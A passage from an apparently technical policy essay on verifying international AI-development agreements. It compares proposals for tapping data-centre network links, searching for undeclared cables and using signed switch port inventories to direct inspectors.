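The working paper therefore leaves the fabric untapped by default and requires each monitored group of accelerators to have its own self-contained fabric. A group can be a few hundred accelerators if it serves models, but for training it may have to include the whole cluster, which at Meta would mean several buildings.

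*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) instead proposes limiting the bandwidth that leaves a group of chips. In its example, 128 chips have fast links to one another and an outside connection fast enough for text but too slow for training with other groups. A single undeclared 100 Gb/s cable would break such a limit, since it carries about 130 times the bandwidth that Cankaya's 256 GPUs need to serve text.

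| | Cankaya's working paper | Cankaya and colleagues | Cankaya's research note |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier taps | The front-end link of each monitored group | Every link between the data center and the outside | Front-end links first, then storage, then samples from the fabric |
| What the tap hashes | Packet contents, in groups | Packet contents, while the gateway rewrites the headers | Message contents, with a time for each hash |
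| Who holds what | The verifier supplies the taps and keeps the hashes; the operator keeps the traffic | The same, with the operator forwarding the hashes | The verifier controls the taps; the operator keeps the traffic |
| What remains unbuilt | A gateway in fixed hardware, and a secure way to install and power the taps | The gateway itself; a software simulation ran at 39 Mb/s, against 100 Gb/s for a typical link | A pilot installation, and taps for copper cables |

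### Two ways to look for X

If each switch in the six-switch example has 64 ports, a verifier who relies on the fabric's own map has to account for all 384 switch ports and the ports on the 16 NICs. If L3 reports port 7 accurately, the verifier learns about the cable to X without entering the building, but altered software can omit the cable from the report.

The alternative is to draw a boundary. If the six switches and their servers are in one locked hall, and the only declared cable out of it is a front-end link, the verifier can tap that link and ignore the 24 fabric links, which stay inside. Two swapped cables at S1 wouldn't matter. But someone has to establish that no other cable leaves the hall, because the taps can't. All three tap proposals make this a precondition, and Cankaya and colleagues leave both the physical monitoring and the search for undeclared computers to others.

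A search of the boundary can find the cable to X only if X is outside it. If X is in the next building, the cable has to pass through a wall, floor or ceiling, so inspectors can search the openings in the hall instead of 352 supposedly empty ports. Until they find it, the tap doesn't help, because X's traffic never crosses the tapped link. At 100 Gb/s, the cable could carry a 1-terabyte model out of the hall in 80 seconds. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator who hid data in the answers from 200,000 GPUs could get a model of that size through their gateway in less than three days. One missed cable could therefore leak data much faster than the hidden channels that the gateway is designed to close.

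If X is in the same hall, its cable doesn't cross the boundary, so a search of the walls won't find it. Any accelerators behind X still have to send their results out through the tapped link, which limits what the operator gains. But the verifier's count of accelerators will be too low. To correct the count, inspectors have to look inside the hall, or draw the boundary more tightly around the declared racks and check every cable that leaves them.

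Repeating sampled computations provides some indirect evidence. If the declared work would keep L3's accelerators busy all day, they have no capacity left to train with the ones behind X. But this doesn't rule out accelerators behind X that work mostly on their own and use L3 only to fetch a model.

The two parts of the boundary strategy score very differently:

| Property | Taps on the declared links | Search for other cables |
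|---|---|---|
| Authentic origin | Good: the hashes come from the verifier's own equipment | Good: the inspectors report what they saw |
| True links | None: a hash describes traffic, not cabling | Good for the cables that inspectors follow |
| Completeness | None: an untapped cable produces no hash | Good at the boundary if the search is thorough, none for the cabling inside |
| Freshness | Good: the taps work continuously | Partial: a new cable can appear after the visit unless guards or cameras watch the boundary |
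| Independence | Good: the operator can check the hashes, and the verifier can detect changes to them | Good if the operator can't steer the inspectors |

### Using a signed port inventory to direct inspectors

If each switch signed an inventory of the state of all its ports, inspectors could check it by counting plugs. In the example, L3 should have six occupied ports, two for spines and four for NICs, but the cable to X brings the total to seven. Across the six switches, the inventory would list 32 occupied ports and an inspector would count 33 plugs, without having to trace any cables. The check is harder in the MRC design, where one plug can carry eight links and one of the eight could go to X. Inspectors would then have to follow the fibres past the point where they separate.

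The operator should hand over the signed inventory before learning which racks the inspectors will visit. Otherwise, it could add port 7 to the list once an inspector was on the way to L3.

Directing the search matters more in a large fabric. If an operator installed every switch in the 131,072-GPU design but only 100,000 of the NICs, the leaves would have 248,576 empty ports. An inspector who examined 3,200 of them at random would have about a 1.3 percent chance of finding a single hidden cable. The same number of checks works well on hashes because an operator who secretly uses a cluster on a large scale has to falsify many records, whereas connecting X takes only one cable.

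Inspectors should divide their time between ports that the inventory flags, such as those with light but no authenticated neighbour, and ports they choose at random, because a dishonest operator would keep port 7 from being flagged.

The inventory could also help before any taps are installed. If the operator says that a group of servers has a self-contained fabric, the port lists show any declared links that leave the group. The verifier could then move the boundary or add taps.

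### Should the verifier use the operator's switches?

Using the switches is practical because they are already installed and every cable in the fabric, including the cable to X, has at least one end on a switch. Signed port lists would take little storage even for the largest design, and the switches could issue new ones all year between inspections. This method would also need no splitters, which weaken the links.

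If the operator is hostile, much of this saving disappears, because the verifier would have to audit every vendor's switch software and make sure nobody changed it on any of 6,144 switches. Guarding the gateways on a few outside links could take fewer people, although they would also have to watch the building.

The main objection is that the inspected party administers the switches, which is a problem even if they come from several vendors. Cankaya's working paper goes further and advises each government to distrust any processing chip it didn't make and assemble itself, even after an inspection. Under that rule, a signature from an ordinary commercial switch would rarely count as proof.

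But the same paper accepts a manifest from the operator without trusting it, because the verifier can test its claims against the hashes. Inspectors could test port inventories against the cables in the same way. The paper also assumes that a government breaking the agreement wants to avoid being caught. Every false port list would add to that government's risk, because an inspector might open the rack it describes. This is a good reason to collect the inventories, but not to skip the physical search. A false entry wouldn't prove a violation, since a software bug could also cause it, and Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

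### Switches in the published proposals

None of these proposals relies on signed evidence about cabling from an operator's ordinary Ethernet switches or controller. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They want verifiers to be able to check which accelerators and network components are connected, and they ask which component should do the monitoring. They point out that NICs and switches can detect only the devices directly connected to them. They suggest encrypting the connections between components, which could also limit how many accelerators an operator can join.

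In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) mention network switches as one place to tap traffic, alongside NICs and InfiniBand connections. Their taps would record random samples, because a full recording would fill a 1-terabyte drive within about ten seconds. They say that confirming from such samples that a cluster ran only its declared program is an unsolved problem. They also suggest that a cluster's main processor could list the identities of all its chips in a signed certificate, which would reveal additions and omissions. This would help count accelerators but wouldn't show how they were cabled.

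In a research note, Cankaya considers modifying the switch chip itself to copy sampled traffic to a monitoring port, which would require the vendor's cooperation. The example is NVIDIA's NVSwitch, which connects accelerators over NVLink. The modified switch would give the verifier traffic to examine rather than a report of the switch's neighbours.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) starts from a declared graph of which devices may communicate. An approval system then gives those devices one another's public keys, and a modified NIC could control the traffic. Switches would have to take part only if they performed calculations on the data. If every NIC on L3 followed these rules and resisted tampering, accelerators behind X couldn't exchange data with the declared ones without approval, even if the hidden cable to X existed. The verifier would be relying on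 the NICs to block that traffic instead of trying to find the cable.

### Attesting hardware from several makers

A statement about the whole cluster would need evidence from many kinds of device. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel et al., 2024) lists remote attestation for disaggregated machines and heterogeneous devices as an open problem. In the six-switch example, the verifier would have to check switches from two makers, the NICs and the accelerators, each with its own keys and software versions. It would also need proof that these particular devices were connected to one another.

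Progress since then has mostly been on individual devices and single-vendor systems. NVIDIA's H100 accelerator has a built-in protected environment, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates attestation on AI accelerators as needing research and development before regulators or treaty inspectors can use it. According to Cankaya's research note, NVIDIA plans to extend protection across processors, GPUs and NVLink, while Google, Amazon and AMD do not encrypt the links between their accelerators. For switches, the draft by Lopez and colleagues offers a signature format that different makers could share. None of this yet gives a verifier one signed record covering an accelerator, its NIC and the switch port at the other end of the cable.
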